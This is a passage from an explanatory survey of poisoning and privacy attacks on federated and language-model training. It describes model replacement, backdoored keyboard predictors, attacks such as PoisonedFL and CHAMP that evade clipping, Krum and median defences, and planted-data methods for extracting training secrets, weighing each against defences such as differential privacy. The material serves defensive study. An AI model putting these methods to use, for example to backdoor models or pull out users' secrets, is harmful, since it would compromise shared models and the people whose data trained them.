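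The server sends the current model to every phone it chooses for a training round, so an adversary can check whether an earlier attack worked. Training also continues after release, so an adversary whose phone misses one round can wait for another.

### One update that replaces the model

The simplest attack is to corrupt the data on a phone. Someone could type the same false sentence hundreds of times and let the keyboard's software train on it as usual. A more capable adversary tampers with the software and writes the update directly, which researchers call *model poisoning*.

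Unmodified training software limits what corrupted data can achieve. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a component that outputs the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1. No typed text can make the phone calculate a slope of 1,000, but an adversary who writes the update directly can enter any value.

A crafted update still has to survive the averaging. Suppose 100 phones make up the whole system, all of them take part in a round, and η is 1, so the server adds the plain average of their updates. One parameter currently stands at 2.0, and an adversary with one phone wants it at 2.5. The model has nearly finished training, so the other 99 phones' changes mostly cancel out and add up to only 1.0. If the adversary submits a change of 0.5, the new value is:

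2.0 + (1.0 + 0.5)/100 = 2.015

If the adversary multiplies the change by 100 before sending it, the new value is:

2.0 + (1.0 + 50)/100 = 2.51

Doing this for every parameter lets the adversary replace almost the entire shared model with one of their own. The general scaling factor is *n*/η, which *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (2025) calls the boost factor. An adversary who doesn't know *n* or η can raise the factor each round until the attack works.

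Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this *model replacement* to plant backdoors. In one experiment, they trained a word predictor on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, 100 per round. The backdoor made it finish chosen sentences with chosen words, such as "buy new phone from" with "Google". After one malicious participant took part in a single round, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, and the model's ordinary accuracy did not change. Further training by honest participants gradually erased the backdoor, but even a weak one, which completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep", remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

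An adversary with several participants can renew the backdoor whenever the server chooses one of them. Adversaries who could alter the updates sent to the server needed to control only 0.01% of users, or about eight people, for the backdoor to work half the time on average over 100 rounds. Those who only corrupted their data needed far more users for a similar effect. The paper's results section gives the figure as 2.5% of users, or about 2,100 people, while its introduction gives it as 400 people.

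### Clipping each update

If the server can see individual updates, it can detect one that has been scaled up a hundredfold and shrink it. *Clipping*, or norm bounding, sets a maximum length τ for every update. An update's length ‖*u*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes. The server multiplies any update longer than τ by τ/‖*u*‖, which reduces its length to τ without changing its direction.

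In the example above, suppose that τ is 1 and that no honest update exceeds it. The server shrinks the adversary's change from 50 to 1, and the new value is:

2.0 + (1.0 + 1)/100 = 2.02

One phone can now move the parameter by at most 0.01 in a round, whatever it sends. In a real keyboard model with millions of parameters, the limit applies to the whole update, so a large change to one parameter leaves less room for changes to the others. Clipping resembles the caps on spam reports, but it limits each person's influence on the model rather than the number of examples they supply.

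Malicious updates can still add up after clipping. Fifty of them could in principle move the parameter by the full 0.5, whether they came from 50 phones in one round or from one phone over 50 rounds. Updates from honest phones counteract this, because training on their data moves the parameter back toward the value that fits that data. The outcome therefore depends on how many malicious phones take part and how consistently they push the parameter.

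The operator also has to choose the limit τ. A high limit lets each adversary do more damage, but a low one slows learning from people whose typing is unusual, because their honest updates tend to be long. Adversaries can also plan for the limit. In a method that Bagdasaryan and colleagues call *train-and-scale*, the adversary trains a backdoored model to completion and then enlarges its update to the limit.

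### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Other defences replace the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose seven phones propose the following changes to one parameter, and the last comes from an adversary:

0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 50

The average is 8.09, far from anything an honest phone sent. The *median*, or middle value, is 1.1. The *trimmed mean* discards the same fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Discarding one of each gives 1.16. In a larger model, the server applies either rule to each parameter separately.

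*Krum* compares whole updates and adopts the one with the closest neighbours. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, set out the calculation. If there are *N* updates and the operator wants to tolerate *f* adversaries, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its *N* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. With seven updates and one adversary, that means four neighbours. The update of 1.0 has the lowest score:

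0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.15

The adversary's update scores more than 9,500. Krum therefore selects 1.0 and discards the other six. A variant, *Multi-Krum*, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

Each rule relies on an assumption about the honest majority. The median works if most of the phones are honest and their values centre on the right answer. The trimmed mean requires the operator to discard at least as many values from each end as there are adversaries. Krum requires a correct upper limit on the number of adversaries and honest updates that are closer to each other than to malicious ones.

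These assumptions fail when honest people differ. Suppose the parameter affects suggestions in Welsh, and two of seven phones belong to Welsh speakers. All seven owners are honest, and their phones propose:

0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 4.8, 5.0

| Rule | Six similar phones and one adversary | Five English speakers and two Welsh speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.09 | 1.49 |
| Median | 1.1 | 0.2 |
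| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Krum, allowing for one adversary | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The median and Krum ignore the Welsh speakers, and the trimmed mean would too if it discarded two values from each end. An adversary can also exploit the variety among users' updates, because a malicious update of 4.9 would look like a third Welsh speaker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that these rules defeat the purpose of federated learning, which is to learn from people whose data differ from what the operator already has.

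How much this reduces accuracy depends on the rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several rules, with no attack under way, on the CIFAR-10 photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 devices. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum only 46.9%, because Krum discards nearly everything the devices have learned. The median reached 84.2%, Multi-Krum 86.2%, and the trimmed mean and clipping both matched plain averaging. A rule that keeps overall accuracy high can still reduce accuracy for a small group such as the Welsh speakers.

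Krum and Multi-Krum also take a lot of computation because the server must compare every pair of updates, while clipping needs only one calculation per phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the upper end in production at 5,000 phones per round, which gives about 12.5 million pairs.

### Hidden updates and proofs about them

An update can reveal something about the text that produced it, so newer versions of federated learning hide individual updates even from the server. The technique is called *secure aggregation*, and in its usual form each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and −1. A and B share the number 40, A and C share 13, and B and C share 27. They send:

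- A: 2 + 40 + 13 = 55
- B: 5 − 40 + 27 = −8
- C: −1 − 13 − 27 = −41

The three messages add up to 6, the same total as the original updates, because every random number appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The server can compute the total but not what any phone contributed. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which each message looks completely random, and they can recover the total if a phone loses its connection.

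Secure aggregation also disables most of the defences above, because the server cannot find the median of the updates, give them Krum scores or clip them without seeing each one. The server could have each phone clip its own update, but an adversary would skip this step. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the server also cannot tell whether a round included a malicious update, or who sent it. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that the server can inspect every participant's update when secure aggregation is not used.

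Cryptographers have found ways for a phone to prove that its hidden update follows a rule. An early system, Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, uses two or more servers that different organisations can run. The phone splits each number into random shares that add up to it, for example 3 into 41 and −38, and sends one share to each server. No server can work out the number from its own share. The phone also sends a proof, split in the same way, which the servers use together to check that the number is in the permitted range. They reject any submission that fails, add up the shares of the others and reveal only the total. The phone's data stay private as long as at least one server is honest.

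EIFFeL, by Amrita Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2022), adapts this idea to federated learning with a single server. Participating phones hold shares of each other's updates and help the server check each update against a public rule, such as a maximum length. ACORN, by James Bell and colleagues (2023), adds *zero-knowledge proofs* to secure aggregation. Each proof establishes that an update is within the length limit without revealing anything else about it. In the example with 100 phones, the adversary could not produce a valid proof for a change of 50 and would have to send a change of 1 or less.

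Such proofs make clipping possible on updates the server never sees, but they cannot show that a phone trained honestly or that anyone really typed its data. A backdoored update scaled down to the limit passes the check just as an honest one does. Even a very strict rule may achieve little. In a protocol that Wang and colleagues attacked, a phone may send only one of two values for each parameter, and an honest phone picks between them partly at random to protect its owner's privacy. A malicious phone picks whichever value suits the attack, so its messages are always valid.

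The proofs also don't show whether 1,000 phones belong to 1,000 people. Because they check each update separately, the server can't use them to compute a median or a Krum score. An operator with some trusted data could compute an update from it, publish that update, and require every phone's update to point in roughly the same direction as its own. That would catch cruder attacks but also reject updates from honest people whose data differ from the operator's.

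Secure aggregation lets the server see the total of the users' updates, so the server can still test the combined model on trusted data after every round. This test would probably miss a keyboard model that recommends one brand of phone after one particular phrase.

### How many phones can an adversary control?

Researchers have usually tested these attacks and defences with a large share of malicious participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that this makes federated learning look much more fragile than it is. In earlier work on attacks that lower a model's general accuracy, researchers assumed that adversaries controlled 20% to 50% of participants, usually in systems of 50 to 100 devices that all took part in every round. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an adversary with 25% of them would control 250 million phones.

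The authors consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for adversaries who corrupt data, and 0.01% for those who send crafted updates, because sending crafted updates requires breaking into the phones. An adversary could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their security restrictions, rent a network of infected phones, or hide malicious code in a popular app. They would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the keyboard's training software. Anyone able to do all this could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

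Even these small shares can amount to many phones. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. For a keyboard with a million users, the same share is only 100 phones.

The table shows the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured when the server used plain averaging with no defence.

| Task | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of devices | Crafted updates, 0.01% of devices |
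|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. For handwritten characters, its results section instead gives losses of about five percentage points for corrupted data and two for crafted updates.

With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at these shares reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. Even when 1% of devices were malicious, the loss was below one point in most settings. The researchers also ran their strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with crafted updates from 0.1% of devices, ten times the share they considered the realistic maximum. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with clipping. Limiting how many examples each device may train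 on worked well against corrupted data, even without any of these rules.

The results support clipping much more strongly than plain averaging, which the paper also calls highly robust. A loss of nine or ten points is serious for a commercial product. Plain averaging did as well as it did partly because the server chose only 25 to 50 devices per round. If 0.01% of phones are malicious, a round of 50 includes at least one about once in 200 rounds, but a round of 5,000 includes at least one about 39% of the time. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that larger rounds make crafted updates more damaging to an undefended server, because a single one can stop the model from learning.

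They also scored each model by the highest accuracy it reached in any round, so a model kept its earlier score even if an attack later ruined it. This is reasonable if the operator notices the damage and goes back to the best version. But they warn that an operator may not notice a smaller loss, because a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%.

Their conclusions also assume that the operator already keeps out fake devices, and cover only attacks on general accuracy. They did not study backdoors, such as the one that 0.01% of users maintained in the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, even though that share of users falls within their realistic maximum.

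### Attacks on the newer defences

Three later attacks challenge the view that federated learning is robust in practice. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) presents PoisonedFL, in which the adversary pushes the model in the same direction in every round. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) presents CHAMP, in which the adversary makes malicious updates resemble honest ones. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack by devices that do not communicate with each other.

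| Attack | Malicious share in the main tests | Multiple of the 0.01% maximum | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedFL | 16.7% (240 fake devices and 1,200 genuine) | About 1,700 | Lower accuracy |
| CHAMP | 10% (one device in ten) | 1,000 | Plant a backdoor |
| XFED | 20% | 2,000 | Lower accuracy |

#### Consistency across rounds

The malicious updates in earlier attacks often cancelled each other out. Xie and colleagues examined two of these attacks and found that, for much of the training, more than 35% of the changes in a malicious update reversed direction from one round to the next. In PoisonedFL, the adversary randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down before the attack begins, and all the fake devices keep to that choice. If the shared model has not moved in the chosen directions over the past 50 rounds, a defence is probably removing the updates, so the adversary makes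 them smaller.

In handwritten digit recognition, this attack raised the error rate from 2–5% to 75–90% under all eight defences tested, which included clipping, the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and voting among separately trained models. With ten possible digits, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. Clipping failed because the small movements it allowed added up over thousands of rounds. The best result for any defence was on shopping records, where the error rate rose from 12% to 28%.

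The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* also describes defences against this attack. One flags devices whose updates keep the same directions for too long. It detected the fake devices accurately until the adversary reversed about 8% of the directions at random in each round. It then detected none, and the attack still succeeded. Another flags devices that send nearly identical updates, but the adversary defeated it by adding random noise.

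The objection about cost is partly met because the adversary does not break into anyone's phone, but instead can use a laptop to run software that imitates many Android phones. But making up 16.7% of a system with a million genuine users would still require 200,000 imitation phones that the operator accepts as real. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators prevent this, and Xie and colleagues assume that they do not. The dispute depends largely on how many imitation phones a real operator would accept, which neither team measured.

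The share of malicious devices matters even for an attack this consistent. If every update has the maximum length and one device in six is malicious, the honest updates must average a fifth of that length in the opposite direction to keep the model in place. If one device in 10,000 is malicious, they need to average only about a ten-thousandth. Xie and colleagues tested fake devices numbering from 1% to 20% of the genuine ones and found that the attack grew stronger as their number increased. Even 1% is about a hundred times the supposed maximum share for crafted updates. So the PoisonedFL results show that clipping and similar rules fail against a large group of fake devices, but they do not refute the claim that these rules work against a very small one.

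#### Attackers who do not coordinate

Mouri and colleagues challenge the argument that large attacks are too hard to organise. They imagine malware that infects phones, waits until the keyboard starts training and then alters the update. Each phone works alone, so there is no central computer for investigators to find and shut down. *XFED* presents this as the first study of model poisoning without coordination, although *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) had already considered backdoor attackers who do not cooperate.

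An infected phone calculates an honest update, then adds a change in the opposite direction. It uses how far the shared model has moved in past rounds to estimate how large a change the server will accept. For example, if the honest update is 1 and the estimated limit on the change is 3, the phone sends 1 − 3 = −2. All infected phones therefore hinder the model's learning without exchanging messages.

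With 20% of participants malicious, the more effective version of the attack reduced accuracy on handwritten digits by about 80 percentage points under several defences, but by only 12 to 15 points under Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. In tests with malicious shares from 1% to 30%, 5% was enough to defeat five of the defences on that task. Most of the tests used 40 to 100 participants, all taking part in every round. One larger test had 50,000 participants, of whom the server chose 500 per round, but a fifth of them were still malicious.

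Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough for real systems. There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion, but experiments in which at least 1% of participants are malicious cannot test a claim about 0.01%. The attack removes the obstacle of coordination, but the malware still has to take control of each phone and tamper with its training software, and that difficulty was the larger part of the original objection. Real malware campaigns show that this kind of attack is possible, but the paper gives no evidence that one could reach 5% of a keyboard's users, which for Gboard would be 50 million phones.

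The most effective defence in these tests was FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to updates that point the same way as its own. It limited the loss of accuracy on handwritten digits to about seven points. But the trusted data must represent the users. When the researchers made the trusted data more lopsided, accuracy on shopping records fell from 74% to 62%.

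FLTrust may also look better in short tests than it would in a long deployment. On pictures of clothing, Mouri and colleagues found that PoisonedFL reduced FLTrust's accuracy by less than three percentage points over 250 rounds. Xie and colleagues trained on the same pictures for 6,000 rounds, and the error rate under FLTrust rose from 17% to 88%. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed, but an attack whose effects accumulate should do more damage over more rounds.

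#### Conformity with honest updates

In CHAMP, the adversary looks for signs that the server accepted the last malicious update. The malicious device trains six small models of its own, three of them with the backdoor and three without, and uses them to learn how a backdoored model responds to the trigger. It then checks whether the new shared model responds in that way. The result sets the balance between two aims in the device's next round of training:

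Loss = backdoor error + α × distance from the shared model

α is 1 minus the average estimated probability, over the last few rounds, that the shared model contains the backdoor. If the server seems to be rejecting the updates, α rises and the device sends something closer to an honest update. If the backdoor seems to be getting through, α falls and the device attacks more strongly.

The trigger was a small white square in the corner of an image. On pictures of clothing, an ordinary backdoor attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Krum and 0.4% against Multi-Krum, while CHAMP succeeded 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. Krum is especially vulnerable because it adopts a single update, so an adversary who imitates honest users' updates well enough can supply the whole model. CHAMP succeeded less often against the median, at 20% on clothing and 29% on photographs.

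These tests made the adversary's task easier in several ways. The malicious device took part in every round, and all ten devices had similar data. For each defence, McGaughey and colleagues also reported the adversary's best result from three ways of measuring distance, but a real adversary who did not know the defence could not pick the best one as reliably. The nine defences did not include clipping.

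With one device in ten malicious, CHAMP does not answer the objection about numbers either. But honest phones may have little or no data that contradict a backdoor, which is why about eight people were enough in the Reddit experiment, where the server used plain averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping combined with random noise, a form of differential privacy, weakened their backdoors but did not eliminate them, and also made the model less accurate. None of the three later papers tested a backdoor with 0.01% of devices malicious and clipping in place, which is the case the operator of a widely used keyboard app most needs to know about.

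## Contributors who extract other people's data

Secure aggregation hides each phone's update, but anyone who uses the finished keyboard can still query a model that learned from other people's typing. Models usually behave slightly differently on their training data than on new data, and these differences can reveal private facts. An adversary who also contributes data can make the differences larger.

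Researchers classify these attacks by what the adversary learns:

- *Membership inference* establishes whether the training set included a particular record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, this reveals a diagnosis.
- *Property inference* establishes something about the training data as a whole, such as what share of a company's emails are negative in tone.
- *Reconstruction* recovers the data themselves, from one missing detail in a known person's record to whole passages the adversary has never seen.

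### Making one record decide the answer

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* how planted examples can make a chosen person's record stand out. Their simplest illustration uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new record by majority vote among the most similar records in its training set.

Suppose a clinic's classifier consults three neighbours and labels scans "ill" or "healthy". An adversary has a copy of Anna's scan, whose correct label is "ill", and wants to know whether the clinic trained on it. The adversary contributes three examples:

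1. A copy of the scan labelled "ill"
2. A copy labelled "healthy"
3. A very slightly altered copy, also labelled "healthy"

The adversary then queries the classifier with Anna's scan. If the clinic trained on her record, the three nearest neighbours are that record and the two exact copies, and the classifier returns "ill" by two votes to one. If it did not, the neighbours are the adversary's three examples, and the classifier returns "healthy". A single query therefore reveals whether the clinic trained on Anna's record, provided that no other scan in the training set is almost identical to hers.

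The adversary needs the classifier's answer about Anna's scan to depend on whether it was trained on her record. Planting many correctly labelled copies would not work, because the classifier would then be right either way.

A similar trick works on neural networks, although they do not classify by voting. The researchers planted several copies of a target image, all with the same wrong label. The model learns that label, but if the correctly labelled original is also in the training data, the model's prediction shifts noticeably back towards the right label. The table shows the effect on one picture of a ship.

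| Copies planted | Confidence in "ship" if the model trained on the picture | Confidence if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% to 100% | 99.98% to 100% |
| 16 | 0.4% to 28.5% | 0% to 2.4% |

Without planted copies, the two ranges overlap almost completely. With 16 copies, any confidence above 2.4% indicates that the picture was in the training set.

### How well the attack works

A membership attack has a true-positive rate, the share of training-set records it correctly identifies, and a false-positive rate, the share of other records it wrongly identifies as training records. Tramèr and colleagues mainly report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, since an adversary learns little from an attack that often flags records that weren't in the training set.

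| Data | What the attack inferred | Without planted data | With planted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Membership | 7% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories) | Membership | 22% | 69% |
| Adult (records of 48,842 people) | Gender | 1% | 30% |

The CIFAR-10 result required eight planted copies of each target, or about 0.03% of the 25,000 images each model trained on. Even one copy raised the true-positive rate by a factor of 1.75. The gender attack used 16 copies, half with each possible gender. Without them, the attack did worse than guessing a person's gender from their other details.

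To see what the CIFAR-10 figures mean, suppose the adversary initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the operator trained on a given record. Without planted data, the attack detects only 7% of the records in the training set, and a positive result raises the adversary's estimate to about 41%. Planted data increases the detection rate to 59% and the estimate after a positive result to about 86%.

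Ordinary membership inference mostly threatens people with unusual data, because unusual records affect a model most. Planted data remove much of the protection that typical records have. For the 5% of images that were hardest to identify, four planted copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%.

The attack also takes less computation. Adversaries normally need to train *shadow models*, which imitate the target model and are built with and without the record, to learn what level of confidence indicates membership. With 16 planted copies, using a single confidence threshold for all images identified 43% of members without any shadow models, compared with 0.1% when nothing was planted.

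These attacks require the adversary to know the record, or something that looks similar, before planting the copies. To test attacks on secrets the adversary does not know, the researchers hid random six-digit numbers in Wikipedia text and trained small language models on it. Planting 64 passages cut the median number of guesses needed to find a secret from 9,018 to 230, but this adversary could also choose the text just before the secret. An adversary who could only repeat the existing text, followed by a string of zeros, reduced the number of guesses needed by a factor of about 3.5.

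An adversary can also target everyone, but this takes far more data. When one of two parties supplied half of the CIFAR-10 training set and gave all its images the same label, the true-positive rate for the other party's images rose from 9% to 16%. This might matter to two hospitals that pool their records, but it would hardly matter to a service with a million users.

### Learning about the group

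Companies that pool data may want to keep totals and averages private as well as individual records. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of several small companies that train a spam filter together. One wants to know how many of the others' emails are negative in tone, which could indicate that business is bad. It contributes negative emails and labels them all as spam.

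The effect depends on how many negative emails the other companies have. Let *p* be the adversary's share of the training set, *t* the share of negative emails in everyone else's data, and *q* the chance that a particular kind of negative email is spam in the honest data. In the poisoned data, that chance becomes:

*q*′ = [*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)*q*] / [*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 10% and *q* is 40%. If 30% of the honest emails are negative, *q*′ is 0.208/0.37, or 56%, and an accurate filter will label such an email spam. If 70% are negative, *q*′ is 0.352/0.73, or 48%, and the filter will label it legitimate. The adversary therefore sends borderline negative emails to the finished filter and checks how it labels them.

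Chase and colleagues tested this on census records and on Enron's emails. The adversary had to decide which of two values was correct, such as whether 5% or 10% of the emails were negative, so random guessing would be right half the time. With 9–10% of the training data poisoned, the attack was right more than 90% of the time for every property tested. It even worked for a random yes-or-no mark that the researchers had added to each record, which was unrelated to the filter's task. An earlier attack that used no poison but could read all the model's parameters barely beat guessing on that mark.

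Better training does not prevent this attack, because the attack relies on the model learning accurately from its data. The adversary's need to supply a large share of that data is a more serious obstacle. One of ten companies could easily supply 10% of a shared training set, but a single user of a popular service could not.

### Participants who watch the model change

A participant in federated learning receives a new version of the shared model every round, and these versions reveal more than querying the finished model would. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) exploits this with a *generative adversarial network*, in which one model generates images and another evaluates them. The adversary uses the shared model as the evaluator.

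Suppose Alice's phone supplies all the photographs labelled "Alice". The adversary trains a generator until the shared model classifies the generator's images as Alice, then contributes those images with the label "Eve". Training on Alice's phone must then teach the shared model more about how her real face differs from the imitations, so that it can separate the two labels. The adversary uses this new detail to make better imitations.

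In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) object that this attack does not recover anyone's actual photographs. The generated images resemble Alice's photographs only because every photograph in her category shows the same face. If the category is "female", the generator produces a generic woman, and nobody can tell from that image which women were in the training set. The attack also assumes that one participant holds all the data for a category, and Melis and colleagues knew of no real system where that was true.

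Their own attack infers facts unrelated to the model's task. The adversary subtracts the last version of the model from the new one, then subtracts their own update, which leaves the sum of everyone else's. The adversary then trains a detector to recognise the traces that a particular property of the data leaves in such updates. While a group trained a model to recognise gender, the detector could tell whether a certain person appeared in a batch of photographs, even when half the batch showed other people. Its AUC was 0.9 (guessing would give 0.5), meaning that it scored a random batch with that person above a random batch without them 90% of the time. From updates based on reviews of healthcare providers, the adversary could identify the doctor's specialty every time.

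Secure aggregation does not prevent this, since the adversary needs only the total. Large groups offer more protection. On image tasks, the attack weakened with more than about a dozen participants, although it could still identify many review authors among 30. A keyboard model that combines updates from thousands of phones per round is a much harder target than a model trained by five hospitals.

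### Language models since 2025

Membership inference without planted data remains fairly weak on large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters and found an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B on a medical dataset. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best attack in that test identified 12% of members.

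Planted data make a large difference to extraction when a company adapts a model using examples from its users. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tried to extract questions that other users had contributed. Their adversary submits an ordinary question with its answer, then a second example in which the user asks for a question on that topic and the assistant replies with the question from the first. The model learns to answer requests such as "Please provide a question about matrices" with questions from its training data, including those from other users.

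In the attack's most successful test, planting 50 examples among 5,040 honest ones raised the share of questions the adversary could extract almost verbatim from 2.4% (about 120 questions) to 8.8% (about 445). This took around 40,000 replies from the model. Results varied widely between models and datasets, and in one setting 100 planted examples raised the share only from 1.2% to 1.3%. The attack was usually weaker when the adversary could write only the user's side of a conversation and the company's own chatbot supplied the replies. The questions were mathematics and coding problems, so the results are more direct evidence of a risk to valuable datasets than of a risk to personal secrets.

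*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that extracts personal secrets from training data. The adversary knows that the data contain a sentence such as "SSN number for Alice is" followed by her social security number, but does not know the number. The adversary plants about 100 similar sentences with random numbers. Each begins with a short string of words, chosen with the help of a similar model, that makes ordinary training push the model away from the random number. Training then reinforces only Alice's real number.

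When the data contained 100 secrets, the attack made six smaller and older models assign a probability above 50% to more than half of the secrets. Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters did so for at least 98 secrets with the attack and for none without it. In federated learning, a single malicious participant out of ten could push between 83 and 100 of the secrets above 50%, but that participant could also alter its own training software.

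These results extend Tramèr and colleagues' main finding to modern language models, but under conditions that favour the adversary. Al Mamun and colleagues trained for 20 passes over the data, which encourages memorisation, and their adversary knew the exact words before each secret. Neither team tested a model during pretraining on trillions of words, where each contributor's share is far smaller.

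Planted data can also mislead people who want to use membership tests to check whether a company trained on their writing. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Really is a Member?* that poisoning can make these tests do much worse than random guessing.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, give the standard definition. A randomised training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models:

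P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

A small ε means that the method is almost equally likely to produce a given model with or without the record. The term δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

Differential privacy limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly identifies 0.1% of non-members as members, its true-positive rate can be at most e^ε × 0.1% + δ. Ignoring δ, that is 0.27% when ε is 1, compared with the 59% that Tramèr and colleagues achieved without this defence. The limit holds however much data the adversary plants, because the definition of differential privacy covers every possible training set, including poisoned ones.

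Operators usually achieve this by clipping and adding noise at each step of training. Suppose 10,000 records each contribute a change to one parameter, and the operator clips every change to at most 1, as a server can do with phones' updates. If the clipped changes add up to 3,000, Anna's record can add at most 1 more, however unusual it is. The operator then adds random noise, typically of about 5. Nobody can reliably tell from the result whether the total was 3,000 or 3,001, but the noise hardly affects what the model learns from the group. Each step still reveals a little, so the operator adds up the privacy loss across training to calculate ε.

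Clipping, which limits each example's influence, is not enough to stop these attacks without added noise. When Tramèr and colleagues tested it, a moderate limit greatly weakened their targeted attack but left ordinary membership inference effective. A very strict limit reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but planted data could still make it up to three times as successful. The strict limit also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

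Al Mamun and colleagues' attack tests candidate numbers by measuring how much better the model scores each one than similar numbers. They say the attack can get past differential privacy, but their results do not support this for meaningful guarantees. The true number ranked first only when the noise was so small that ε was infinite, which is no guarantee. At ε = 10, it ranked in the top 100 and scored below the average of the false candidates. The adversary in this test could also alter the training procedure, which a data contributor normally cannot do.

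Differential privacy does not hide facts about the whole group. Chase and colleagues point out that it offers no guarantee against their attack, because the share of negative emails does not depend on any single record. For the same reason, protecting each photograph does not hide what Alice looks like if her phone supplied thousands of them. An operator can instead protect each participant's entire contribution, but when Melis and colleagues tried this with their small groups, the model failed to learn.

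### One contributor and ten fake accounts

The same guarantee limits poisoning, since a record that barely affects the model cannot do much damage. Ma and colleagues proved that when δ is zero, an adversary who changes *k* records can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^(*k*ε).

Suppose a spam filter trained on honest data has a 1% chance of blocking a particular company's bid, and each account may contribute one record. If the filter is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1, a single malicious contributor can raise that chance to at most 1% × e, or 2.7%. For ten fake accounts, the limit is 1% × e¹⁰, or about 22,000%. Because this limit is above 100%, the privacy guarantee no longer rules out a filter that almost always blocks the bid.

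| ε | Limit for one contributor | Limit for ten fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | None |
| 1 | 2.7% | None |
| 2 | 7.4% | None |

Ten accounts would not necessarily succeed. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, differential privacy seemed to protect models better than the theory predicts. But an operator who wants a guarantee must either use a very small ε or keep out fake accounts.

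Fake accounts weaken only the limit on manipulation, so Anna's single record keeps its full protection however many the adversary opens. Her protection would weaken if the same secret appeared in ten of her records, because the guarantee would then have to cover all ten.

What counts as one record therefore matters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters, trained from the start with ε of at most 2. The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). It is much weaker for someone whose writing fills 50 sequences, and it leaves an adversary who supplies 50 much more room to manipulate the model.

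### The cost in accuracy

Noise does less harm when each training step combines more examples, so Google trained VaultGemma on about 518,000 sequences per step. The model still performs far worse than Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. It performs roughly as well as GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
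|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Some of the gap with Gemma 3 probably comes from improvements unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma uses the data and methods of the older Gemma 2. In return, the researchers found no memorised text when they prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training passages, although they found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

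### Removing duplicates and filtering outputs

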